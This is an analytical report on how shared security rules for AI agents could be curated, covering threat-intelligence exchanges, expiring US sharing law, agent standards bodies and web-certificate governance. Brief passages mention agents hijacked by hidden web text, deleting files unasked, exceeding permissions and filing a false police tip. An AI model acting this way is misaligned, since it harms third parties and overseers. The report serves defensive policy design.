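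Members with other software need a common format, such as STIX, a standard for recording threat data. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to match, the date from which it is valid and, optionally, an expiry date. TAXII is a protocol for transferring this data between computers. A member's software requests everything added to the TAXII server since its last request, so a member that checks hourly receives indicators half an hour late on average. The member then decides whether to block matches or only log them. An agent's host could load the bank's file hash into a deny-list in the same way.

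### Who pays and who benefits

When a bank reports malware it already knows about, the report mostly helps others. Suppose the report costs $3,000 in staff and legal time and carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity costing $500,000. The bank's expected cost is $8,000. If the warning saves each of 200 other members $100 on average, together they gain $20,000. The sector would be $12,000 better off overall, but the bank would bear the cost, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Maschmeyer (2020) calls the failure of threat information to reach those who need it a collective action problem.

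Legal protection could remove at most the $5,000 of expected legal and reputational harm. The bank would still lose $3,000 by reporting, so something else has to make the report worthwhile.

In a small group, members notice who never contributes. The Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members are mostly security companies, makes contributing a condition of membership. Such groups can work well. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, nine of whom also used shared sources. One interviewee, at an oil and gas company, said that the sector's own network often had information before the paid providers did.

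Selling intelligence solves the contributor's problem but shuts out organisations that cannot pay. Bouwman and colleagues found that leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Civil society groups were the third most common subject of two vendors' reports, although few could afford to read them.

### How much the lists catch

Judging by the available measurements, a curator that could buy or join every list would still miss most threats. For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 lists of suspicious internet addresses and eight lists of malicious file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included public lists, paid services and Facebook's exchange for companies.

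The researchers measured coverage with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so the telescope reveals computers that scan the internet for weaknesses. It recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. Combined, the lists of scanners contained less than 2% of these addresses, and only around 10% of the ones that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

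The lists also overlapped little, and for botnets, malware, exploits and spam, over 97% of addresses appeared on only one list. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from 2016. Larger lists were not reliably faster or more accurate. Most scanner lists added an address one to three days after the telescope first detected it.

Some entries were clearly unsuitable for automatic blocking. One list contained an address for GitHub, and others contained addresses for Dropbox and Bing. A person investigating an attack can ignore such entries, but a host that automatically blocked the GitHub address would stop most coding agents from fetching or publishing code.

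Scanning is only one kind of threat, and these lists were mostly cheap or free, so expensive intelligence might have been better. Bouwman and colleagues gained access to two leading vendors' data through an internship at a customer. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups came from both. When both listed the same indicator, the second vendor did so more than a month after the first on average, based on only 44 cases.

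The overlap gives a rough idea of what both vendors missed. Over five months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If each had found indicators independently of the other, these percentages would also be their shares of everything there was to find. A customer who bought both would then have had:

1 − (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.013) ≈ 14%

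The estimate is too low if the vendors watched different victims, and too high if both tended to find the most conspicuous attackers. The customers interviewed worried more about wasting their analysts' time than about missing threats, so they liked short, well-chosen lists. An agent's host has no analysts, but false blocks waste its users' time in the same way.

### What a volunteer coalition added

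*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition mostly collected information from existing industry sources, even though membership was free and its volunteers shared a common cause. The coalition had over 4,000 members and published a free list of malicious domains.

This happened because the coalition automatically checked each proposed domain with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of dozens of antivirus scanners, and admitted it only if enough of them flagged it. This kept false alarms low, but many of the members' own submissions failed because the scanners did not yet detect them. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the published list concerned COVID-19.

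Those few entries were the most useful. *Helping hands* reports that existing systems had already identified 25.1% of the COVID-related domains when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of domains on the whole list. A curator of agent rules that admitted only attacks existing scanners already detect would probably make the same mistake, since members would join to learn about new attacks. The provisional entries described earlier would let the curator act on a member's report while a person checks it.

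More recent studies suggest that sharing has grown without becoming much more useful for behavioural rules. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX objects from public sources. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them, and only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule for detecting an attack. Existing channels therefore carry many known malicious files and addresses but almost no descriptions of dangerous patterns of action.

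Services also disagree about the targets. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence Accuracy Completeness Relevance and Freshness* tested 600 indicators in February 2025. Its weighted verdict matched AlienVault's for 87.4% of them, VirusTotal's for 79.4% and MetaDefender's for 39.6%. Geras and Schreck (2024) interviewed 25 experts for *The “Big Beast to Tackle”* and observed that many organisations want good intelligence but may struggle to check its quality systematically.

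### Legal protection with an expiry date

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of contributing. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with each other or the federal government, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The protection covers only the sharing, so a bank that loses its customers' data can still be sued over the loss.

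The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for exchanging indicators automatically. The system, Automated Indicator Sharing, is free and uses STIX and TAXII. In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that use of the system was at its lowest level since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. This was partly because a major federal contributor stopped sharing over security concerns. Losing one contributor would have mattered less if the system had had many active ones. The Act was in force throughout those years, so a lack of legal protection cannot explain the decline.

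The protection has since become less certain. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods, usually as part of bills that fund the government. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). The current extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House of Representatives passed that stopgap by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September (Santaliz, 2026, *House clears government shutdown threat before midterms*). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap, which would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

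A longer renewal has support in both parties. Three dozen business groups asked Congress in November to extend the information-sharing law for ten years, as Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over online speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

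Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing since the original expiry, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. Members who already trust each other seem to have kept sharing. Agent makers and their customers are more likely to be newcomers, and their lawyers would have to approve a programme whose protection might end within weeks.

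### The vulnerability catalogue's funding scare

Dependence on one sponsor can threaten a widely used sharing system. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that researchers, vendors and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit, runs it under a contract with the US government.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the board of the CVE vulnerability catalogue that the contract to run it would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which paid for the work, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Several board members announced a CVE Foundation that would seek more varied funding, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May.

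The extension postponed the deadline but did not add a second sponsor. Despite its wide use, the catalogue failed the earlier test of surviving without its largest funder. A rival catalogue would only partly solve this, because having two sets of numbers for the same flaws would undo much of the benefit of numbering them. A shared agent policy would have the same weakness if many companies' manifests referred to rules by one curator's identifiers.

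Public funding can also shrink without running out. Daniel said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was now adding context to only some CVE entries. He blamed cuts to staff and budgets.

### The proposed sharing centre for AI threats

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on how to set it up was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel the need to create a parallel group.

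Plans for other bodies have since appeared. In July, Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it.

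IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's threat-sharing centre, thinks a new centre for AI threats is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that existing centres already discuss it, and that nothing prevents the government from sharing what it knows today. IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but its argument is sound for attackers who use AI to write phishing emails or malware. The argument does not cover agents that cause harm without an attacker.

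### Reports about an agent's own behaviour

A report that an agent misbehaved exposes the company that made the agent, whereas an ordinary threat indicator, such as a malicious email sent to a bank, mainly exposes the attacker. The bank may be embarrassed, but a sharing centre can leave out its name, and thousands of other banks may have received the same email.

| Incident | Whom a report exposes | What others could install |
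|---|---|---|
| An agent installed a package that stole passwords | mainly the attacker | the package's name and file hash |
| Hidden text on a web page hijacked an agent | the attacker, and the agent's maker for a weak defence | the page's address and a pattern for the text |
| An agent deleted files without being asked | the maker, and perhaps the customer who set it up | a rule about deletion |

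Removing names helps less in the last case because only a few companies make the leading models, and a transcript detailed enough to be useful may reveal which model was involved. The 2015 Act may not help either, because it protects the sharing of information about threats to the security of computer systems, and an overeager agent with valid permissions may not count as one. Daniel thinks the existing wording could cover much of what AI companies need to share but would benefit from an update. His example, however, is distillation attacks, which also come from outsiders, who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

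In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed a channel for such reports, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify any organisation affected, and analyse causes together without assigning blame. Its governance would prevent any one vendor from controlling the findings. SAFE could also publish detection rules and machine-readable policies, which would make it a curator.

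Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that existing ways of disclosing vulnerabilities don't suit agents. When a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to release and no CVE number to assign. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary. They are also the easiest to conceal, because a failed attempt may leave no trace outside the company's own logs. If the agent does break into someone else's system, the company may expect the victim to find out.

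Aviation offers a stronger incentive to report. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. SAFE cannot make a similar promise, because it has no authority over regulators or courts and its draft leaves existing legal obligations in place. It would have to depend on members' goodwill, or on their fear that others will report them. Outside testing adds to that fear, as the UK's AI Security Institute has already published evidence of harmful behaviour by models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

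SAFE could reduce the risk to a contributor by publishing the rule without describing the incident that led to it. If Anthropic had reported the false police tip in confidence, other companies could have received a rule requiring approval for submissions to the police without learning whose agent was involved. Those companies could not see the evidence for the rule, so an independent reviewer would have to check it against Anthropic's report. Someone would still need to tell the Philadelphia police that the tip in their files was false, since they would not learn this from a rule for other agents.

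## Standards bodies as curators

Companies that would not accept a rival's rules may accept those of a standards body, an organisation whose participants agree on technical documents by a published procedure. Take the rule that an agent needs a person's approval before it submits anything to the police. A standards body could issue three separate things:

- a format: how to write the rule so that any host can read it
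- a conformity test: a way to check that a host really does stop and ask
- the content: the rule itself, with the list of official addresses

So far, the main standards efforts for agents have issued only formats or tests, which leaves someone else to curate the rules.

### What the current efforts issue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agent standards on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative aims to help industry develop standards, support open-source protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes NIST's own contribution to standards as "voluntary guidelines".

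NIST took comments on a paper about agent identity and authorisation until April. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on the subject. Like other work on identity checks, these publications leave each company to decide which actions to forbid.

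The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has two relevant groups. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, explains that one is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but leaves enforcement to others. The other, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to a website cryptographically. The Philadelphia police could have traced the false tip themselves if Anthropic's test agent had identified itself this way and they had kept the record.

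The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages, has a community group on protocols for agents. Anyone can join, but community groups publish reports rather than W3C standards.

OWASP published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025, including goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. A security team can use the list to check its policy for gaps, but an entry such as "tool misuse" does not specify which tool calls a host should block. In *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft matches each risk with a feature of its toolkit and claims that no earlier toolkit addressed all ten. The list has no conformity test, so Microsoft decides for itself what counts as addressing a risk. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group hosted by the standards organisation OASIS, publishes guidance on secure design, which engineers also have to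 turn into rules.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, comes closer to working software. It opened in December 2025 with three projects and had ten by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba each contributed one of the four newest projects. All ten are protocols, formats or software. Anthropic's contribution is a format for agent skills. The foundation maintains the format, but the operators of skill registries decide which skills to carry.

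AIUC-1 is a private standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents and revises the standard every quarter. Auditors test companies against its requirements and certify those that pass. Companies must have safeguards against unsafe tool calls, but each company decides which calls are unsafe and writes its own rules. Arranging insurance gives the curator a reason to be strict, since a certified agent that causes damage may lead to a claim. But the curator also needs customers, who may prefer an easier test.

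| Effort | Format | Conformity test | Rules ready to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's initiative | guidelines for others to use | no | no |
| IETF groups | in progress | no | no |
| W3C community group | reports only | no | no |
| OWASP's risk list | names for risks | no | no |
| CoSAI | design guidance | no | no |
| Agentic AI Foundation | yes | for some projects | no |
| AIUC-1 | no | yes | no |

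### Two specifications called ACS

Flanagan finds less duplication among the IETF and W3C groups than their names suggest. But two specifications for checking agents' actions overlap almost completely and have the same initials.

Zenity, which sells security products for agents, launched the Agent Control Standard at its own conference on 27 May 2026. Six days later, Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification. Both specify when a host must pause an agent and which verdicts a policy can return, and both use the permissive MIT licence. Their launch announcements show that they differ in the details.

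| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Started at | Zenity | Microsoft |
| When the host checks | on input, a tool call, the move from planning to action, a stored memory, code execution, or a call to another agent | at startup and shutdown, on input and output, and before and after each model call and tool call |
| Verdicts at launch | allow, deny, modify | allow, warn, deny, escalate |

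A curator who wanted to reach users of both Microsoft's specification and the Agent Control Standard would have to write many rules twice. The police rule fits Microsoft's "escalate" verdict, but none of the Agent Control Standard's three verdicts sends an action to a person, so its host would need another way to ask. A rule about what an agent may store in its memory fits the Agent Control Standard better, because that standard has a check for memory storage, while Microsoft's specification would catch it only if the agent stored memories through a tool. The curator would also have to test both versions, because a mistake in translating a rule could leave users of one version unprotected.

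Futurum, an analyst firm, sees the clash as early evidence that standards for controlling agents will stay fragmented. MCP spread because a shared way to connect tools threatens nobody's business. But Futurum argues that cloud companies use control over what agents may do to keep customers on their platforms, so they would be reluctant to depend on a competitor's system unless regulators made them.

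The argument is plausible, but the two launches are weak evidence for it. Six days is too short for Microsoft to have written a specification in response, so the companies probably worked in parallel. Their failure to coordinate beforehand does not show they would refuse to merge the formats later. A better test, which Futurum also proposes, is whether agent frameworks build in support for the Agent Control Standard. In June 2026 the major frameworks had not, though the standard was only a month old.

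### What "vendor-neutral" means

The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement promised that "No single company owns, controls or commercially gates the specification". Both coordinators it named, Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros, worked at Zenity. The announcement quoted Fernando Montenegro of Futurum in support of the standard, but a month later he wrote that its "center of gravity" was a single security vendor.

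The promise and the criticism can both be accurate because "vendor-neutral" has several meanings. It can mean that a specification works with every vendor's products, or that its licence lets anyone copy it. The Agent Control Standard was designed to work with every vendor's products, and its licence allows copying. But one company may still write most of a specification and so decide what it contains. If that company's engineers wrote 80% of the changes and it moved them to other work, the specification would lose most of the people who understood it, even though everyone else could still use the text.

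Other companies have since joined in. Pillar Security, which also sells agent security, has described its role in the first version in a post that invites readers to request a product demonstration. Companies that build such products know a lot about the subject, so their involvement is not improper, but they also gain customers if a standard requires agent platforms to provide places where their products can plug in. The makers of those platforms would have to build these places, and may want fewer of them.

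The Agent Control Standard also now belongs to a non-profit. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* lists it as part of the OWASP GenAI Security Project. OWASP's ownership makes it harder for Zenity to close or rename the project, but does not by itself change who does the work. The most convincing evidence of neutrality would be the project adopting a change that Zenity opposed. The lack of such a case proves little, because the project is only half a year old.

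Microsoft's specification raises the same question more plainly, because it is a module of Microsoft's own toolkit. Microsoft tests that versions of the software for different programming languages return identical verdicts on the same input. But these versions share a core written by Microsoft, so their verdicts would match even if the core contained a mistake. A stronger conformity test would compare Microsoft's software with an engine that another company wrote from the specification alone.

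### The toolkit's move to a foundation

When Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, it wrote that agent governance was "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and that it hoped to move the project to a foundation. Microsoft was in contact with OWASP's agent security initiative, CoSAI's working groups and the LF AI & Data Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation.

The move does not appear to have happened. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* listed ten projects in early December 2026, and the toolkit was not among them. Microsoft has continued to present the toolkit alongside its own products. In May, *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) recommended using it with Microsoft's framework for building agents, under the slogan "Better Together". In August, Microsoft's *MCP safety & evaluation with the Agent 365 CLI* (2026) paired it with another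 Microsoft product.

Moving a large project takes time, and Microsoft set no deadline for moving the toolkit. The Linux Foundation also lists Microsoft as a supporter of TRACE, a specification for tamper-resistant evidence of what an AI system did while running. But in November Microsoft announced that its Foundry service included a managed policy engine for agents, so it now has a commercial product similar to the toolkit it wants to give away. Until the toolkit moves, Microsoft employees decide which outside rules it includes. One of them refused to make the toolkit's core depend on Agent Threat Rules.

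Moving Microsoft's toolkit to a foundation would give it a neutral owner but would not by itself supply people to maintain it. At the Agentic AI Foundation, a technical committee checks the health of a proposed project and then requires open governance and efforts to attract more contributors. The foundation provides infrastructure and publicity, but the project's own team continues to do the work. Microsoft would therefore have to keep paying its engineers or find others to replace them, or nobody would maintain the toolkit.

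The Agentic AI Foundation could also own the toolkit without curating any rules. Adam Lin, for example, would still decide what goes into Agent Threat Rules, which supplies some of the toolkit's examples.

### Who can afford to take part

One argument for standards bodies is that their procedures are fair. A traditional body publishes drafts, answers written objections and hears appeals, which would meet several of the conditions for accountability. It also tries to balance interests. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, normally expects no single interest group, such as producers or users, to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards.

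The newer bodies for agents are less balanced. A membership list from the Agentic AI Foundation's launch contains 49 names, all of them companies. The highest tier has eight members, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some members, such as Uber, mainly use agents rather than sell them, but none represents the owners of small websites or people whom someone else's agent might harm. The Gates Foundation joined in September 2026 to represent the needs of underserved communities, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

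The IETF charges no membership fee, but useful participation takes time. At $1,000 a day, an engineer who spends one day a week on a standard costs an employer about $50,000 a year. A large vendor can pay for several engineers, but an archive of old films that might be put on a piracy list by mistake cannot pay for one, and may not know that a committee is discussing the rule that would affect it.

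An open vote can also favour whoever brings the most people. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the US National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in the National Electrical Code. A panel of experts agreed, but makers of competing steel conduit then recruited 230 new members to attend the annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to this conduct.

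The danger would be greater for a shared agent policy. Many American states and cities chose to adopt the electrical code into law, whereas a vote to block a rival's connector could reach every subscriber's agents overnight, without any such choice. A standards body that listed individual products would therefore need to limit how many votes one company can control, including those it pays for. It should also keep makers of competing products out of the decision. The five accountability conditions would still matter, because the maker of the plastic conduit won in court only eight years after the meeting.

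### How long agreement and adoption take

Agreement is often slow even when participants want the same thing. The IETF set up its AI preferences group in early 2025, and Flanagan still described the format as a work in progress in October 2026. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* concludes that standards for carrying decisions about agents between systems lag behind what companies are trying to build.

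Adoption then adds its own delay. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, argues that agents need open standards. He recalls that American card companies switched to chip cards years after the rest of the world. Card networks published the first chip standard in the 1990s, but most American shops had little reason to replace their terminals until October 2015, when the networks began to make whichever side had not upgraded pay for certain kinds of fraud. The example supports his view but also shows that a good standard may have little effect until somebody penalises those who ignore it. Browser makers can penalise certificate authorities that break the CA/Browser Forum's rules.

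Once a body has published its rules and companies have adopted them, the delay for each later rule depends on how often the body issues updates. Suppose it releases new rules every 90 days and threats appear at random times in between. If all other steps were instant, a threat would wait between 0 and 90 days for a rule. Using the earlier assumption about how long threats last, with a mean lifetime of T days, the share of activity that the rules could stop is:

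(T / 90) × (1 − e^(−90/T))

A public consultation of 30 days would multiply this by e^(−30/T).

| Mean lifetime of the threat | New rules every 90 days | With a 30-day consultation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.05% | practically 0% |
| 30 days | 32% | 12% |
| 5 years | 98% | 96% |

A standards body's consultation gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes in a policy. The delay makes almost no difference when a danger lasts for years, but when a threat lasts a month, it removes most of the policy's already small benefit.

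More frequent meetings would not solve the problem, because there would be too much to discuss. If new rules arrived at the early pace of Agent Threat Rules, a committee that met every two weeks would have 77 to review at each meeting, and ten minutes on each would take nearly 13 hours. Members would soon approve most rules without reading them, as many users do with permission prompts.

### Rules that suit the procedure

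Consensus works best for rules that will still be correct in several years and that do not name a product. Examples include rules that an agent must get a person's approval before submitting anything to the police, must never let text in a document determine where it writes data, and may not widen its own permissions. The details need careful argument, since an agent that manages a company's accounts may have to change permissions as part of its job. Objections from many kinds of user are useful here, and a delay of a few months does little harm.

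A standards body can also write templates for rules that depend on local context, such as a spending limit that each company fills in. It could publish a conformity test with each template. For example, the test could check that the host blocks a payment when the limit is missing. A company could learn from a similar test that its data-leak rule does nothing until somebody labels the data.

For rules about purposes, a shared set of test cases for classifiers would help more than agreed wording. Some of the cases would be kept secret so that vendors could not tune their products to pass.

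Lists of malicious packages and web addresses need a different arrangement, and the internet already has a model for it. Many IETF protocols rely on registries, such as lists of permitted codes, that need new entries long after the standard is finished. The IETF sets the criteria for an entry, and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority keeps the list. For many registries, a designated expert reviews each request, so entries can be added without revising the standard.

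A standards body for agents could likewise agree on what evidence justifies blocking a package, how long a provisional entry lasts and who hears appeals, then leave daily decisions to a small paid staff. The staff would face harder cases than most internet registries do, because the maker of a blocked package may lose its business, while few people have reason to dispute a protocol code.

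## Web certificates: shared rules enforced by a few browser makers

The web already separates general criteria from daily decisions. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of companies, votes on how organisations may issue web certificates. Each browser maker decides for itself which of those organisations its software trusts.

### What a certificate authority vouches for

A certificate authority confirms who controls a web address. When a bank wants a certificate for its domain, it creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and sends the public one to an authority. The authority asks the bank to place a particular code on the site or in the domain's records, which only someone who controls the domain could do. If the code appears, the authority signs a certificate that links the domain to the public key. A visitor's browser checks the signature and uses the key to confirm that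 it has reached the bank's server.

Each browser has a list of root certificates from the authorities its maker trusts. An authority normally keeps its root's private key offline and uses it to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys sign the certificates for individual sites. The browser accepts a site's certificate if it can follow the signatures back to a root on its list.

A certificate does not show that a site is honest. A phishing page can have a valid certificate for its own misleading address, so browsers also need deny-lists such as Safe Browsing.

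Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any domain. The bank may choose its own authority carefully, but an attacker who breaks into a different one can still obtain a certificate in the bank's name. If a browser trusted 50 authorities and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

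The CA/Browser Forum has two classes of voting member, certificate issuers (the authorities) and certificate consumers (mostly browser makers). Its *Bylaws* require a proposal to win at least two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and 50% plus one of those cast by consumers, with at least one yes vote from each class. Abstentions do not count. The public can read the discussions, and outsiders can apply to take part, but website owners and users have no vote.

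Browser makers can therefore block a rule that certificate authorities want. Sectigo, a large authority, describes a ballot on checking domain control that failed because no browser maker voted for it, although several authorities did.

The bylaws give the Forum "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft hold that power through their root programmes, which determine the authorities their software trusts. The programmes require authorities to follow the Forum's rules, pass audits and report their own mistakes.

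Browser makers also add requirements of their own. In *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), DigiCert warned customers that Chrome would remove three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026. Chrome was removing them because it requires authorities to use separate roots for website certificates, not as a punishment. Pogorelec's *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) reports that from March 2027 Chrome will also show warnings on sites whose authorities use certain P-256 keys. Google publishes early proposals for comment in the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* and sometimes changes them in response, but it makes the final decision.

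### The votes on certificate lifetimes

A long dispute over certificate lifetimes shows what happens when the Forum's two classes disagree. A certificate can become wrong before it expires, for example when a domain changes hands and the previous owner still has a working certificate. The authority can revoke it, but browsers do not reliably detect the revocation. If a thief copies a site's private key at a random moment and nobody notices, the thief can use the certificate for half its lifetime on average, which is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and about 24 days for a 47-day one. But shorter lifetimes mean site owners have to renew more often, which is a lot of work without automation.

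In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to about 13 months. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven consumers voted yes, but only 11 issuers voted yes, while 20 voted no and two abstained. The proposal failed, with support from 35% of the issuers that voted yes or no.

Apple then imposed the limit alone. In February 2020 it announced that its devices would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that lasted more than 398 days. Authorities could still sell longer ones, but few customers would buy a certificate that didn't work on an iPhone. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the Forum wrote it into its own rules that summer. A participant in *Ballot SC22*, the Forum's email discussion of the 2019 proposal, had already raised the possibility that root programmes would impose shorter periods if the vote failed.

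In 2025 Apple proposed a much steeper reduction, and this time no issuer opposed it:

| Ballot | Issuers: yes / no / abstain | Consumers: yes / no / abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: about 13 months | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 / 0 | failed |
| 2025: 47 days by 2029 | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 / 0 | passed |

The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) will also require certificate authorities to recheck control of a domain if their last check is more than 10 days old. The previous limit was 398 days.

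Between the two votes, six issuers changed from no to yes, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy. Three others that had voted no, including Entrust, abstained the second time. Renewal software had improved since 2019, which made short lifetimes easier to accept. But issuers had also learned that a no vote could not delay the browser makers for even a year, so the result does not show that they all agreed with the change.

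### What happens when browsers stop trusting an authority

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, lost the browsers' trust almost as soon as its failure became public. An intruder used its systems to create false certificates from 10 July 2011, including one for all of Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked some of the certificates and told the public nothing. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran reported a strange warning from Chrome, and the next day Google, Mozilla and Microsoft moved to block DigiNotar. The security company Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate.

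Dutch government sites also used DigiNotar. Mozilla at first exempted certificates issued under the government's own root, but dropped the exemption when the government withdrew its trust a few days later. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request so that sites had time to switch. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

Symantec was much harder to remove because it had issued a large share of the web's certificates. In January 2017 a researcher found certificates that Symantec should never have issued, and Google's investigation grew to cover at least 30,000. Symantec disputed that number. Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, 21 months after the discovery. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which offered customers free replacements. In October 2018 Mozilla postponed its own full rejection of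 Symantec certificates because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used them.

In March 2024, Entrust was found to have issued more than 26,000 certificates with a required field missing, and it was slow to revoke them. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of broken commitments. The change applied to certificates issued after 11 November, about eight months after the problem emerged. Older certificates worked until they expired, so sites could switch providers at their next renewal. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

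On 30 May 2025, Google announced that it would also stop trusting, by default, certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) describes a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises over the previous year. Companies could choose to keep trusting the two authorities on their own computers.

Browser makers responded within hours to a more dangerous failure at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, in October 2026. Each of the private keys eMudhra had generated for eight intermediate certificates was a whole number below 256. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) worked the keys out from the public certificates and found that one was the number 4. Anyone who did the same could have created a certificate for any website. According to *eMudhra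 kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026), eMudhra blamed an error in April 2025 that produced a weak set of keys alongside the intended ones.

Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* reports that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. But iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* notes that the certificates had been public for about 18 months. Detection therefore accounted for almost all of the update latency, and an instant response from Mozilla would have shortened the total by about 0.02%.

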